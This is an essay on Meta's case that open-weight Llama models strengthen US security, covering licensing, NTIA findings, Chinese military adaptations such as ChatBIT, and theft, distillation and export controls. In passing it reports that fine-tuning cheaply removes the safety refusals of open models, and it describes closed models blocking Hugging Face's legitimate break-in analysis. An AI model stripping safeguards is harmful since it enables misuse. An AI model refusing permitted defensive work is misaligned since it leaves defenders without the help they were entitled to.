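# Meta's national-security case for open American AI models, and Llama for defense

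## What Llama is and how its release became a security question

Llama is a family of large language models, AI systems that read and write text. Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has released them since February 2023. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download a Llama model and run it on their own machines, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models on servers they control and sell access to the models. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, argued that giving American models away strengthens the United States against China. Critics, including some in Congress, thought the practice handed American technology to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Meta's newer models are called Muse, and some of them are closed, but the dispute developed around Llama between its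 first release and November 2024.

### Weights, and what a download gives away

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them together with billions of stored numbers called weights, and predicts the next piece of text, then the one after that. To train the model, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions improve. The largest Llama model of 2024 has 405 billion weights, and Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* page gives its training time as 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 3,500 years on a single chip. Training produces a set of files, and anyone who has those files and suitable hardware can run the model.

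The developer of a closed model keeps the files containing the model's weights. Customers send text to the developer's servers through a website or a programming interface (API) and get text back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files. The fullest official account of what publishing them changes is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

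Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it privately. A hospital can use it to process patient records without sending them to anyone, and an army can do the same with intelligence reports. As NTIA notes, this privacy also means that the developer cannot see what people do with the model.

Anyone with a copy of the model can also fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task. *Responsible Use* (2023), an essay on Llama 2 from the think tank New America, describes a chatbot for prospective students. The team takes the general model, which already answers questions, and trains it further on information about colleges. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Customers of some closed models can fine-tune them too, but only through the developer's service, where the developer can inspect the data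 and refuse.

Fine-tuning removes refusals as easily as it adds knowledge. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as instructions for a weapon, but this training only adjusts the model's weights, and further training can undo it. Lermen and colleagues undid it in the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, according to the literature survey in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). People also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, which is called jailbreaking, but the developer of a closed model can watch for these tricks and block them.

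A closed developer can shut an account or withdraw a model, but Meta cannot recall weights it has released. It could ask a hosting site such as Hugging Face to take them down, but people who already have the files can pass them on by other means. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of their risks as irreversible.

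### From LLaMA to Llama 3.1

Meta released the first model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023 (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). The terms allowed only research use. Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (used here to mean weights), and Meta allowed commercial use. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 followed on 23 July 2024 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, compared with two trillion for Llama 2.

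The models' sizes matter for the security argument. A small Llama runs on an ordinary computer or even a phone, while the 405-billion-parameter version needs several data-centre chips. The largest version also performed much better. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta reported that the largest chat-tuned version scored 87.3% and the smallest 69.4%.

With Llama 3.1, Meta also changed its terms on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had prohibited using Llama's outputs to train other companies' models. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, developers may do this from Llama 3.1 on if they credit Llama, and any model they train this way and distribute must have a name beginning with "Llama". A developer who could not afford to run the 405-billion-parameter model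 daily could therefore still use it to generate training data for a smaller one. The permission applied worldwide, including to Chinese developers.

### Open weights and open source

Meta calls Llama "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has objected since Llama 2. In its first complaint, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI said Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Llama's licence discriminates between users and between fields of use, which an open-source licence must not do.

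On 28 October 2024, a few days before Llama became a news story about China, the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI. It says that anybody may use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data themselves, since some data cannot lawfully or safely be shared. Meta's description of the pretraining data for Llama 3.1 gives only a token count, a cutoff date of December 2023 and the phrase "a new mix of publicly available online data", which is too little for anyone to rebuild the model.

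The missing data are a further reason not to call Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* held that the restrictions on use were enough to disqualify Llama under the old definition of open source, so there was no need to bring up the new one. Llama is therefore an open-weight model.

Meta says it keeps the term "open source" because its meaning for AI is unsettled. "There is no single open source AI definition", a spokesperson said in reply to the OSI, as quoted in Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). Earlier that year, Meta had told the NTIA that openness is a spectrum and that it counts a model as open when the weights are publicly available for research and commercial purposes. It defended withholding the training data on privacy grounds and added that nobody needs the data to fine-tune the model. The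 second point is true and covers most of what Llama's users want to do, but it does not help someone who wants to know what the model learned from.

There are also reasons that Meta did not give. The European Union's AI Act makes exceptions for open-source models, as heise online's *Open Source Initiative presents AI definition* points out, so the label can have legal consequences there, and it may come to have them in the United States. *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) draws a comparison with encryption software, which can fall under US export restrictions unless its makers publish it with no limits on further distribution. If Washington treated model weights the same way, it could matter a good deal whether a licence with conditions counted as open. It is unclear how much any of this influenced Meta. On its help page, Meta answers the question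 of whether Llama models are open source by saying that they come under "a bespoke commercial license".

### The licence in autumn 2024

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), dated 25 September, set out the newest Llama terms that autumn. It gives users a free, worldwide right to use, copy, modify and redistribute the models. In return, users must obey the law, including trade rules, and display "Built with Llama" on products that contain the model.

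Under one condition of the licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before a version's release has no rights to that version unless Meta grants them, and Meta may refuse. The clause dates from Llama 2, when Fortune (2023) called it little noticed. A start-up that passes 700 million users after the release keeps its rights, so in practice the clause affects a few of Meta's largest competitors and does not affect military laboratories.

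Llama's licence incorporates a separate acceptable-use policy, which bans military use. Among activities that risk death or bodily harm, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting weapons and military technology. Separate items cover weapons development and the running of critical infrastructure. Meta used the same words for the military ban in its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and kept them for Llama 4 in 2025, as the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences, shows. Unlike the Llama 3.1 policy, the 3.2 policy also bans removing the model's safety measures.

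The military clause names no country, so as written it barred the Pentagon and its contractors as well as the PLA. The practical difference was that an American agency could ask Meta for an exception.

The policy is hard to enforce because Meta does not hold the copies and states that it cannot see what goes into or comes out of a downloaded model unless the user shares or publishes the text. It therefore depends on outsiders to report breaches, and the policy gives an email address for doing so. The licence lets Meta terminate the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. A user who refuses would face a lawsuit in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction. That is a real threat to a company with customers and assets in the United States, but it is hard to see how it would matter to a military research institute in Beijing. *Chinese researchers develop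 AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang's Reuters report on the PLA-linked work, says that Meta has "limited ways" of enforcing these provisions, which seems an understatement. The work came to light because the researchers had described it in academic papers, and Meta would otherwise have had no way of knowing about it.

Large or heavily used models are a partial exception. NTIA observes that they tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more effect than on a private machine. This makes the 405-billion-parameter model easier to police than a 13-billion-parameter one, at least in countries where an American company's legal demands are taken seriously.

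### Washington takes up open weights

The US government had taken up the question a year earlier, in October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order acknowledged that open weights could bring substantial benefits to innovation, but also "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model". It created a legal category, the dual-use foundation model, for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if it had safeguards against such uses. Section 4.6 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on dual-use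 foundation models with widely available weights and to report to the president.

The NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024 and received 332 comments. Meta conceded more in its response than it usually did in its public statements. It wrote that a developer cannot patch an open model after release the way it can patch ordinary software, and that hostile states would probably use open weights. It also wrote that some models should stay closed, and that because of the cost it might not make business sense to release a model "at first, or even at all".

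Meta argued against restrictions on open models by saying that closed models are less secure than they look, since their weights can be leaked or stolen. It pointed to the arrest that March of a Chinese national in California over the alleged theft of AI trade secrets from Google. The case shows that closed models carry a risk, but a public release gives the weights to far more people than a theft does. Meta also argued that open models were catching up with closed ones anyway, so secrecy would bring little benefit. Its evidence, that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, is weak because GPT-3 dated from 2020 and OpenAI had long since replaced it. Meta thought the gravest danger was that the United States would restrict its own open models while other countries kept releasing theirs.

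The NTIA published its conclusions on 30 July 2024 (NTIA, 2024). It assessed the marginal risk of open weights, counting a danger only if it met three conditions. The danger had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than with search engines or other existing technology. It also had to come from future models and exceed the danger from those already released, because a rule cannot recall weights that are already public. By this standard, the evidence did not settle whether restrictions were warranted, nor did it show that they never would be. The NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but collect evidence, including on how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones, and stay ready to act.

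The agency acknowledged that waiting has a weakness, because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Proof that a model is dangerous may therefore arrive only after its release, when it is too late to withhold it. Meta, for example, had put the weights of Llama 3.1 405B online a week before the report appeared.

### The first days of November 2024

- **1 November:** Reuters reported that researchers at PLA-linked institutions had used Llama to build ChatBIT, a question-answering model for military use.
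- **The same day:** In that report Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use of its models by the PLA "unauthorized".
- **The days after:** The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Michael McCaul, cited the case as proof that the country needed export controls on AI, as Meyer recorded.
- **4 November:** Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

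## Meta's case that open American models make the country safer

Zuckerberg made the security argument in July 2024 in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay that accompanied Llama 3.1. Its short passage on China deals mainly with theft. In November, when Meta opened Llama to defense agencies, Clegg added an argument about global standards. The two arguments rest on different facts and are easier to judge separately.

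### Theft, and who loses when models are closed

Zuckerberg thought that closing American models would not keep them out of Chinese hands, which is the usual argument for closing them. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* quotes him as writing that America's adversaries "are great at espionage", that stealing models that "fit on a thumb drive" is relatively easy, and that most technology companies are far from making it hard. He is right about the size, since the 405-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and would fit on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. It is harder to judge whether a spy could reach the files, and his critics dispute that one could.

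Meta argues that if China gets the models whether or not they are open, closing them has no benefit and only keeps them from people who do not steal. The few large companies that built the best models and the hostile states that stole them would have access, while start-ups, universities, small businesses and America's allies would miss out.

Even if theft is not certain, the argument holds if delaying China by keeping models closed is worth less than what everyone else loses. That loss is smaller than Zuckerberg makes it sound, since a start-up can usually pay for access to a closed model. But the start-up gives up the privacy and control it would have with a downloaded model, and it has little protection if the supplier raises the price.

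Zuckerberg also called "decentralized and open innovation" the advantage of the United States, meaning that many firms and laboratories working on a shared model will improve it faster than a few companies working privately. Pablo Chavez, a former head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared Zuckerberg's argument with an article that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published the same month. Altman wanted to withhold leading AI from China and thought the United States could still protect it. Chavez reads Zuckerberg as assuming that Chinese actors were already inside the system, so the only defence left was to keep advancing.

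But Chinese firms can also build on open models, so openness favours the United States only if Americans do this better than their rivals. Chavez points out that neither Altman nor Zuckerberg discussed China's own open-source AI community, which already looked fairly strong.

Zuckerberg's answer was that leading companies should work closely with the American government and its allies to achieve "a sustainable first-mover advantage". It is not obvious how this would work, since the whole world can download an open model on the same day. The lead would have to come from something other than the weights, such as access to the model before release, engineers who know it well, or more computers to run it on. Chavez thought these details suggested a more closed system than Zuckerberg's headline did.

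The last step of the argument depends on computing power. If everyone has models of roughly the same generation, those with more computing power can check those with less, because they can run more copies for longer. A government with ten thousand chips can search its own software for flaws much faster than a criminal gang with ten can search for a way in. The government still has to fix every flaw, because the gang needs only one. The argument is reasonable for criminals and terrorists, but it applies to China, which Zuckerberg listed among "states with massive resources", only if the United States and its allies keep a large lead in computing power. In 2024 he offered no plan for keeping that lead.

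### An American standard

In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, the post that announced Meta was opening Llama to defense use, Clegg predicted that as open models improve and spread, the world will settle on an open standard for AI, as it did with the operating systems Linux and Android. He thought this would happen "whether the United States engages or not", and that the standard would become part of infrastructure, manufacturing, finance and online commerce around the world. Because China was investing heavily in its own open models, Clegg saw a choice between an American standard and another country's.

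Zuckerberg argues that releasing models does little harm, and Clegg argues that it brings a large gain. Either argument could hold without the other. If American companies could protect their weights perfectly, Zuckerberg's argument about theft would fail, but the world would still adopt somebody's open models, and Clegg would still want them to be American. If no standard ever formed because users switched freely between models, Clegg's argument would fail, but closing American models still would not keep them from China if China could steal them at will.

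Language models are easier to switch between than operating systems, which makes it harder for one to become a standard. Programs written for one operating system often fail on another, which discourages users from switching. A language model takes in text and returns text, so many developers can replace one with another in an afternoon. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg described a mechanism that Clegg had left out. He expected that as more people used Llama, chip makers and developer platforms would tune their products to it, making it cheaper to run and attracting more users. That is a real advantage, but it gives users less reason to stay than an operating system does.

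It is also unclear how much power an American standard would give the United States. Chinese companies run Linux as freely as American ones do. Android supports Clegg's argument better because an American company, Google, directs it, but Chinese manufacturers sell Android phones in China without Google's services. Clegg hoped for infrastructure "rooted in democratic values and safeguards", but anyone who can fine-tune a model can change the values reflected in its output. The United States would therefore probably benefit more from customers, suppliers and influence over later versions.

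### What Meta gains

Zuckerberg has been fairly frank about Meta's own interest. Meta has to follow Apple's rules to reach users on Apple's phones, and Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that he called this experience a "major reason" for his push for open AI. He does not want to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He also pointed out in 2024 that Meta's business does not depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away does not undercut its revenue. Advertising brought in $46.8 billion of Meta's $48.4 billion in revenue in the last quarter of that year.

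Fortune (2024) reported that people at Meta who supported opening Llama 2 expected outside developers to improve it faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone, which would help it catch up with its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta could ever charge for something that customers had received free, and what would happen if someone took the model on "a hacking spree". On the 2025 call, Zuckerberg compared Llama to Open Compute, the project through which Meta shares its data-centre designs. He said Meta "weren't first to building the system", so keeping the designs to itself had little advantage.

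Meta's interest in promoting open models is not evidence about whether spies can copy weights or whether the world will settle on a standard. It is a reason to check Meta's factual claims against other sources. OpenAI has the opposite interest, since it sells access to its models, and discounting both companies' arguments would not settle the dispute.

The argument has a weakness, because the country benefits only if American companies keep releasing good models, and a company that shares because it is behind has less reason to share once it catches up. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported, and Meta later kept its flagship model, Muse Spark, closed at launch. By August 2026 he was planning to auction extra computing power for Meta's AI, which makes the claim about not selling access less true. A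 government that accepts Clegg's argument would be unwise to rely on Meta alone.

### After DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released open-weight models that rivalled the best American ones and, by its own account, had cost a fraction as much to train. The Japan Times (2025) wrote that DeepSeek was "pressure-testing" Zuckerberg's strategy. Zuckerberg saw the release as support for the strategy, telling investors on 29 January that the news had "only strengthened our conviction". He said there would be a global open-source standard and that "for our kind of national advantage, it's important that it's an American standard". He added that Meta hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances.

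He was partly justified in this. Clegg had warned three months earlier that China was racing to build open models, and DeepSeek was a very good one. But it complicated the idea that openness is a specifically American advantage. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that DeepSeek had benefited from work by Meta and others, TechCentral reported. If so, openness had helped both countries, and the remaining question was which it helped more. DeepSeek also made the theft argument less important, because a country that can train such models itself has less need to steal them.

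Meta made the standards argument to the Trump administration in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Meta wrote that export controls on open models would "take the U.S. out of that race" and leave companies like DeepSeek to set the standard, "embedding authoritarian values in the global tech ecosystem". It also asked federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and sought an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use under copyright law, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

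Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, which quotes Meta's 2025 submission, observes that both Meta and OpenAI used DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became well known. The observation is fair, since Meta had made much the same case to the NTIA a year earlier. In that 2024 filing, Meta conceded that hostile states would probably use open weights. The 2025 submission had a different tone, and did not mention Chinese military use of Llama or use the word "safety".

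The administration accepted much of the reasoning, and its Action Plan of July 2025 made an argument very close to Clegg's. The plan said American open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might come to build on them, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

### The summer of 2026

A year later the dispute had widened, and policymakers in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese models inside the United States. In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the leading American models. On 24 July, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and 21 other companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

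The signatories of the letter on American leadership argue mostly that open weights help the American economy by giving businesses cheaper models for routine work, more suppliers to choose from and control over their own data. They never name China. They admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models "can be breached" too. They keep little else of the earlier argument about theft. The original signatories included Mistral, a French company.

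OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign the letter at first. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, also lists Google but not Anthropic. The long list of signatories makes the agreement look stronger than it is, since a company can oppose a ban on open weights and still keep its own best models closed.

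Zuckerberg's Wall Street Journal article of 28 July, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), does not mention China either. It is about superintelligence, or AI beyond human ability, and the danger that a few institutions will control it. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court while in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. In 2024 he wanted well-equipped institutions to check smaller bad actors, but he now wants individuals to check the institutions. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said he was "personally more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks that others discuss.

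Zuckerberg wrote about China again on 10 August, this time without discussing espionage, in Meta's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that companies copy and absorb one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He concludes that any policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He allows that a lab with a longer lead might be right to spend more time on new dangers.

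He also explains how the government could get the early advantage that he had left vague in 2024. Labs would lend it engineers and give it intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. Officials could then find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public release without delaying it. This works only if officials can tell from a partly trained model what the finished one will be able to do, but some abilities may appear late or come from the final stages of training.

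Zuckerberg opposes blocking Chinese models, arguing that a block would leave Americans with worse AI controlled by fewer companies. He wants American open models to win by being better, and he asks for looser rules on training data and distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". That principle is hard to limit to one country, because a Chinese lab that trains its model on an American model's answers is also learning from what it can observe.

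Zuckerberg's claim about the month raises a problem for open release. If rivals copy quickly and a month matters, publishing a leading model's weights gives them that month. He could reply that a delay, unlike a release, keeps American users waiting, or that rivals can already learn a good deal from a closed model's answers. Both replies have some merit, but neither removes the problem entirely. Meta can reduce it by opening smaller or older models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Meta distilled the small Muse Glimmer models, released with the essay, from the larger Muse Spark.

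### Do chip controls fit with free weights?

In the same essay, Zuckerberg supports chip export controls, which he credits with slowing foreign labs. This seems inconsistent at first, because a foreign lab can download a model trained on chips it isn't allowed to buy.

A good reply is that weights are easy to copy, so controls on them are hard to enforce, whereas advanced chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. Chips were also missing from the 2024 argument. If everyone has similar models and the side with more computing power prevails, the United States has to keep more computing power than China, and export controls are one way to do that. Zuckerberg nearly makes this connection when he writes that defenders will have more computing power to get more out of "the same models". He adds that they will sometimes have more advanced models as well, which means keeping some models back.

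The argument applies best to work that needs many chips, such as training the next model or running thousands of agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) against a network, and poorly to work that needs only one copy of a modest model. An army that wants a 13-billion-parameter model to sort intelligence reports can run it on hardware that export controls barely restrict, and Meta built Muse Glimmer to run on a laptop.

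Open release and chip controls are compatible, but open release offsets some of the controls' benefit. How much depends on how far the released model is ahead of what Chinese labs already have. If it is well ahead, they save months of work and a great deal of scarce computing power. If they already have an equally good model, they gain little from the American one, but it is also less likely to become the world's standard.

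## The case that open release is a security risk

The best-known evidence against open release is ChatBIT, a Chinese military model built on Llama that made the news in November 2024. It proves that PLA researchers could adapt Meta's weights for intelligence work without Meta's permission, but it is much weaker evidence that they gained anything important.

### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2024), published in a Chinese defence journal, describes a Llama model adapted for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news sites. The six researchers thought existing language models invented too much for this work, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned the Llama model on them. Two of the researchers, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes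 of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The other four came from two civilian universities, the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

The researchers started from LLaMA-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model, according to their abstract. Some copies of Pomfret and Pang's Reuters report name Llama 2 13B, but they date the model to February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. By the time the researchers' paper appeared, Meta had moved on to Llama 3.

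The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that another team had fine-tuned from the same LLaMA model. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and short phrases a model's answer shares with a reference answer. On 100-point scales, ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These gains are small, given that only ChatBIT had military training. The measures are crude, because an answer that copies the reference but gets one number wrong scores almost as well as a correct one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but these scores are weak evidence for that.

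Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, recounts an example from the ChatBIT paper. When the researchers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got the answer wrong. The researchers chose the example, so it is hard to know how typical it was. Reuters also reported that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. That figure seems to come from a claim about Vicuna's general ability, and it does not show that ChatBIT is close to GPT-4 at intelligence work.

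Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities. The researchers had not explained how they defined performance, or said whether the model had entered service. Neither they nor China's defence ministry replied to questions. In the paper, the researchers said they hoped to extend ChatBIT to "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making".

Meta called any PLA use unauthorized and played down the work. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at the company, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that go into most models. But that much data is needed to train a model from scratch, which Meta had already done. Fine-tuning needs far less. Her stronger objection was to ask what new capabilities the researchers had achieved.

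*The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a November 2024 Just Security article that the think tank CNAS also posted, called the first Llama "ancient by AI standards" and pointed out that China already had its own models that matched some American ones. These are good reasons not to be alarmed by ChatBIT itself, but they are a weaker answer to concerns about later models, since the PLA can download a far more capable model in the same way.

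### Jamming, war games and police reports

Other Chinese researchers used newer versions of Llama. Cheung describes work at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, on how a fighter aircraft can jam enemy radar. Llama 2 chose the overall jamming settings, and a separate program, trained by trial and error, made moment-to-moment adjustments. In one simulation, the combination raised the program's reward score by about 25 to 31%. The researchers designed that score to encourage good jamming, so a 25% increase does not mean that 25% more aircraft would survive.

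Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, a state arms maker under US sanctions, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in war games. Police researchers studied using Llama-based models to summarise incident reports, sort them by type and help officers decide where to respond first, including in the city of Yueqing.

Llama also appears in Chinese military patent applications. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, found that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology applied in October 2024 to patent a system for processing satellite images. The application refers repeatedly to two small Llama models. Two months later, Geng's institute at the Academy of Military Science applied to patent a way of turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. That application mentions Llama alongside Chinese models such as Qwen and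 ChatGLM.

Haver also found references to closed American models in these documents. The academy's War Research Institute, for example, proposed using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API to help fine-tune a model for collecting data on political and economic events. Keeping a model closed therefore did not put it entirely out of reach, although OpenAI could at least cut off a customer it identified.

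By late May 2025, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in Chinese military procurement papers, some of them repeat references to the same document. The PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek quickly once its models were good enough. This suggests that Llama had been convenient for Chinese military researchers but not essential. It is unclear how much these tools have improved Chinese intelligence, and Haver warns that the companies selling them have reason to exaggerate.

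### What release gives away

The general argument against open release does not depend on ChatBIT. Releasing a model gives rivals free and permanent access to the product of expensive training, and rivals short of advanced chips gain the most.

Open release gives criminals and terrorists a model they could never have trained themselves. They can cheaply remove its refusals, and the developer can't monitor them or close their accounts. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* records the hope that limits on some models, especially those trained on biological data, would make it harder to design or obtain biological weapons. It also describes staged release, in which a developer first gives a few people access, then expands access as it learns about the risks.

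This risk had become more pressing by 2026 because downloadable models were close to the best closed ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in their ability to carry out cyberattacks and related work. If that gap holds, an open model will probably be able to do within the year whatever a closed model can do but refuses to do today, and users can remove the open model's safeguards. The estimate does not cover how often criminals choose open models or how much more damage they do with them.

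Defenders use the same models, and safeguards can block their legitimate work. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* describes how the model-sharing site Hugging Face tried using American closed models to investigate a break-in. The models blocked parts of the analysis because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face ended up running an open Chinese model on its own machines. Foundation Capital has an interest here because it invests in start-ups that rely on cheap open models, but the example is fair.

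The same argument is harder to make about biology. A company can fix a software flaw soon after finding it, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Equal access may therefore help defenders in cybersecurity but attackers in biology, so the case for restricting a model depends a good deal on which dangerous things it can do.

### Would China get the weights anyway?

Zuckerberg argues that China will steal closed models anyway. Even if he is right, theft takes time and sometimes fails, whereas a public release guarantees China the weights on the first day. The security benefit of keeping models closed depends on how long a lead it gives the United States.

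Suppose an American laboratory has a model that China would need 12 months to match on its own (the numbers here are invented). If the laboratory publishes the weights, its lead is zero. If it keeps them closed and there is an even chance that spies copy them after six months, the expected lead is half of 12 months plus half of six, or nine months. In general, if L is the time China needs to catch up unaided, p the probability of theft and t the time until the theft, the expected lead is (1 − p) × L + p × t.

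If a Chinese company can also distil the model, and has a copy good enough for its purposes after three months, the lead can't exceed three months, however well the laboratory guards its files.

| Invented case | Expected lead without distillation | Expected lead with distillation in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | 0 months | 0 months |
| Weights closed, 50% chance of theft after six months | 9 months | 3 months |
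| Weights closed, 90% chance of theft after one month | 2.1 months | 1.2 months |

So the theft argument works only if theft is both very likely and very fast. Even a 90% chance of theft leaves a lead of 1.2 to 2.1 months here, and Zuckerberg himself puts a high value on two months. But if China already has an equally good model, L is zero and keeping the American model closed gains no time. Any lead is also useful only if somebody uses it to prepare.

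Outsiders can't easily estimate the chance of theft, because laboratories don't publish the details of their defences and successful spies have good reason to keep quiet. Companies that sell closed models spend heavily on protecting their weights, according to Just Security's 2024 article. This should make theft slower and less certain than copying a file onto a thumb drive, but a determined government might still succeed.

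There is more public evidence about distillation. According to the same article, Alibaba's Qwen repeatedly told users it was Claude, Anthropic's closed model. This suggests distillation but doesn't prove it, since a model can also pick up such phrases from chatbot conversations posted online. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copied its models' abilities by systematically querying them.

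In April 2026 the White House responded to these complaints by promising to help companies share information and detect such copying, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that month to identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

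Distillation is probably a bigger problem than theft for the case for keeping models closed, because a company has to let people question a model in order to sell it. Closing that route is expensive. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

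### From the ENFORCE Act to the proposals of 2026

After the Reuters report on ChatBIT, McCaul said that Congress needed the ENFORCE Act, an export-control bill, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". The bill could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models, according to Just Security. A milder version is hard to design because a file on a public website can be downloaded in any country, so a developer that may not send weights to China can't post them publicly at all. The developer would have to check each user's identity, which another Just Security article says would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

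The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but not open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. This was odd for a rule meant to keep capable models from China, since a company could avoid it by publishing the weights for everyone. The Commerce Department later announced it would not enforce the rule.

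After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, some officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with developers of Chinese open models, but backed off when Silicon Valley objected, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Such measures might help American companies or their customers, but the PLA could still use Chinese models.

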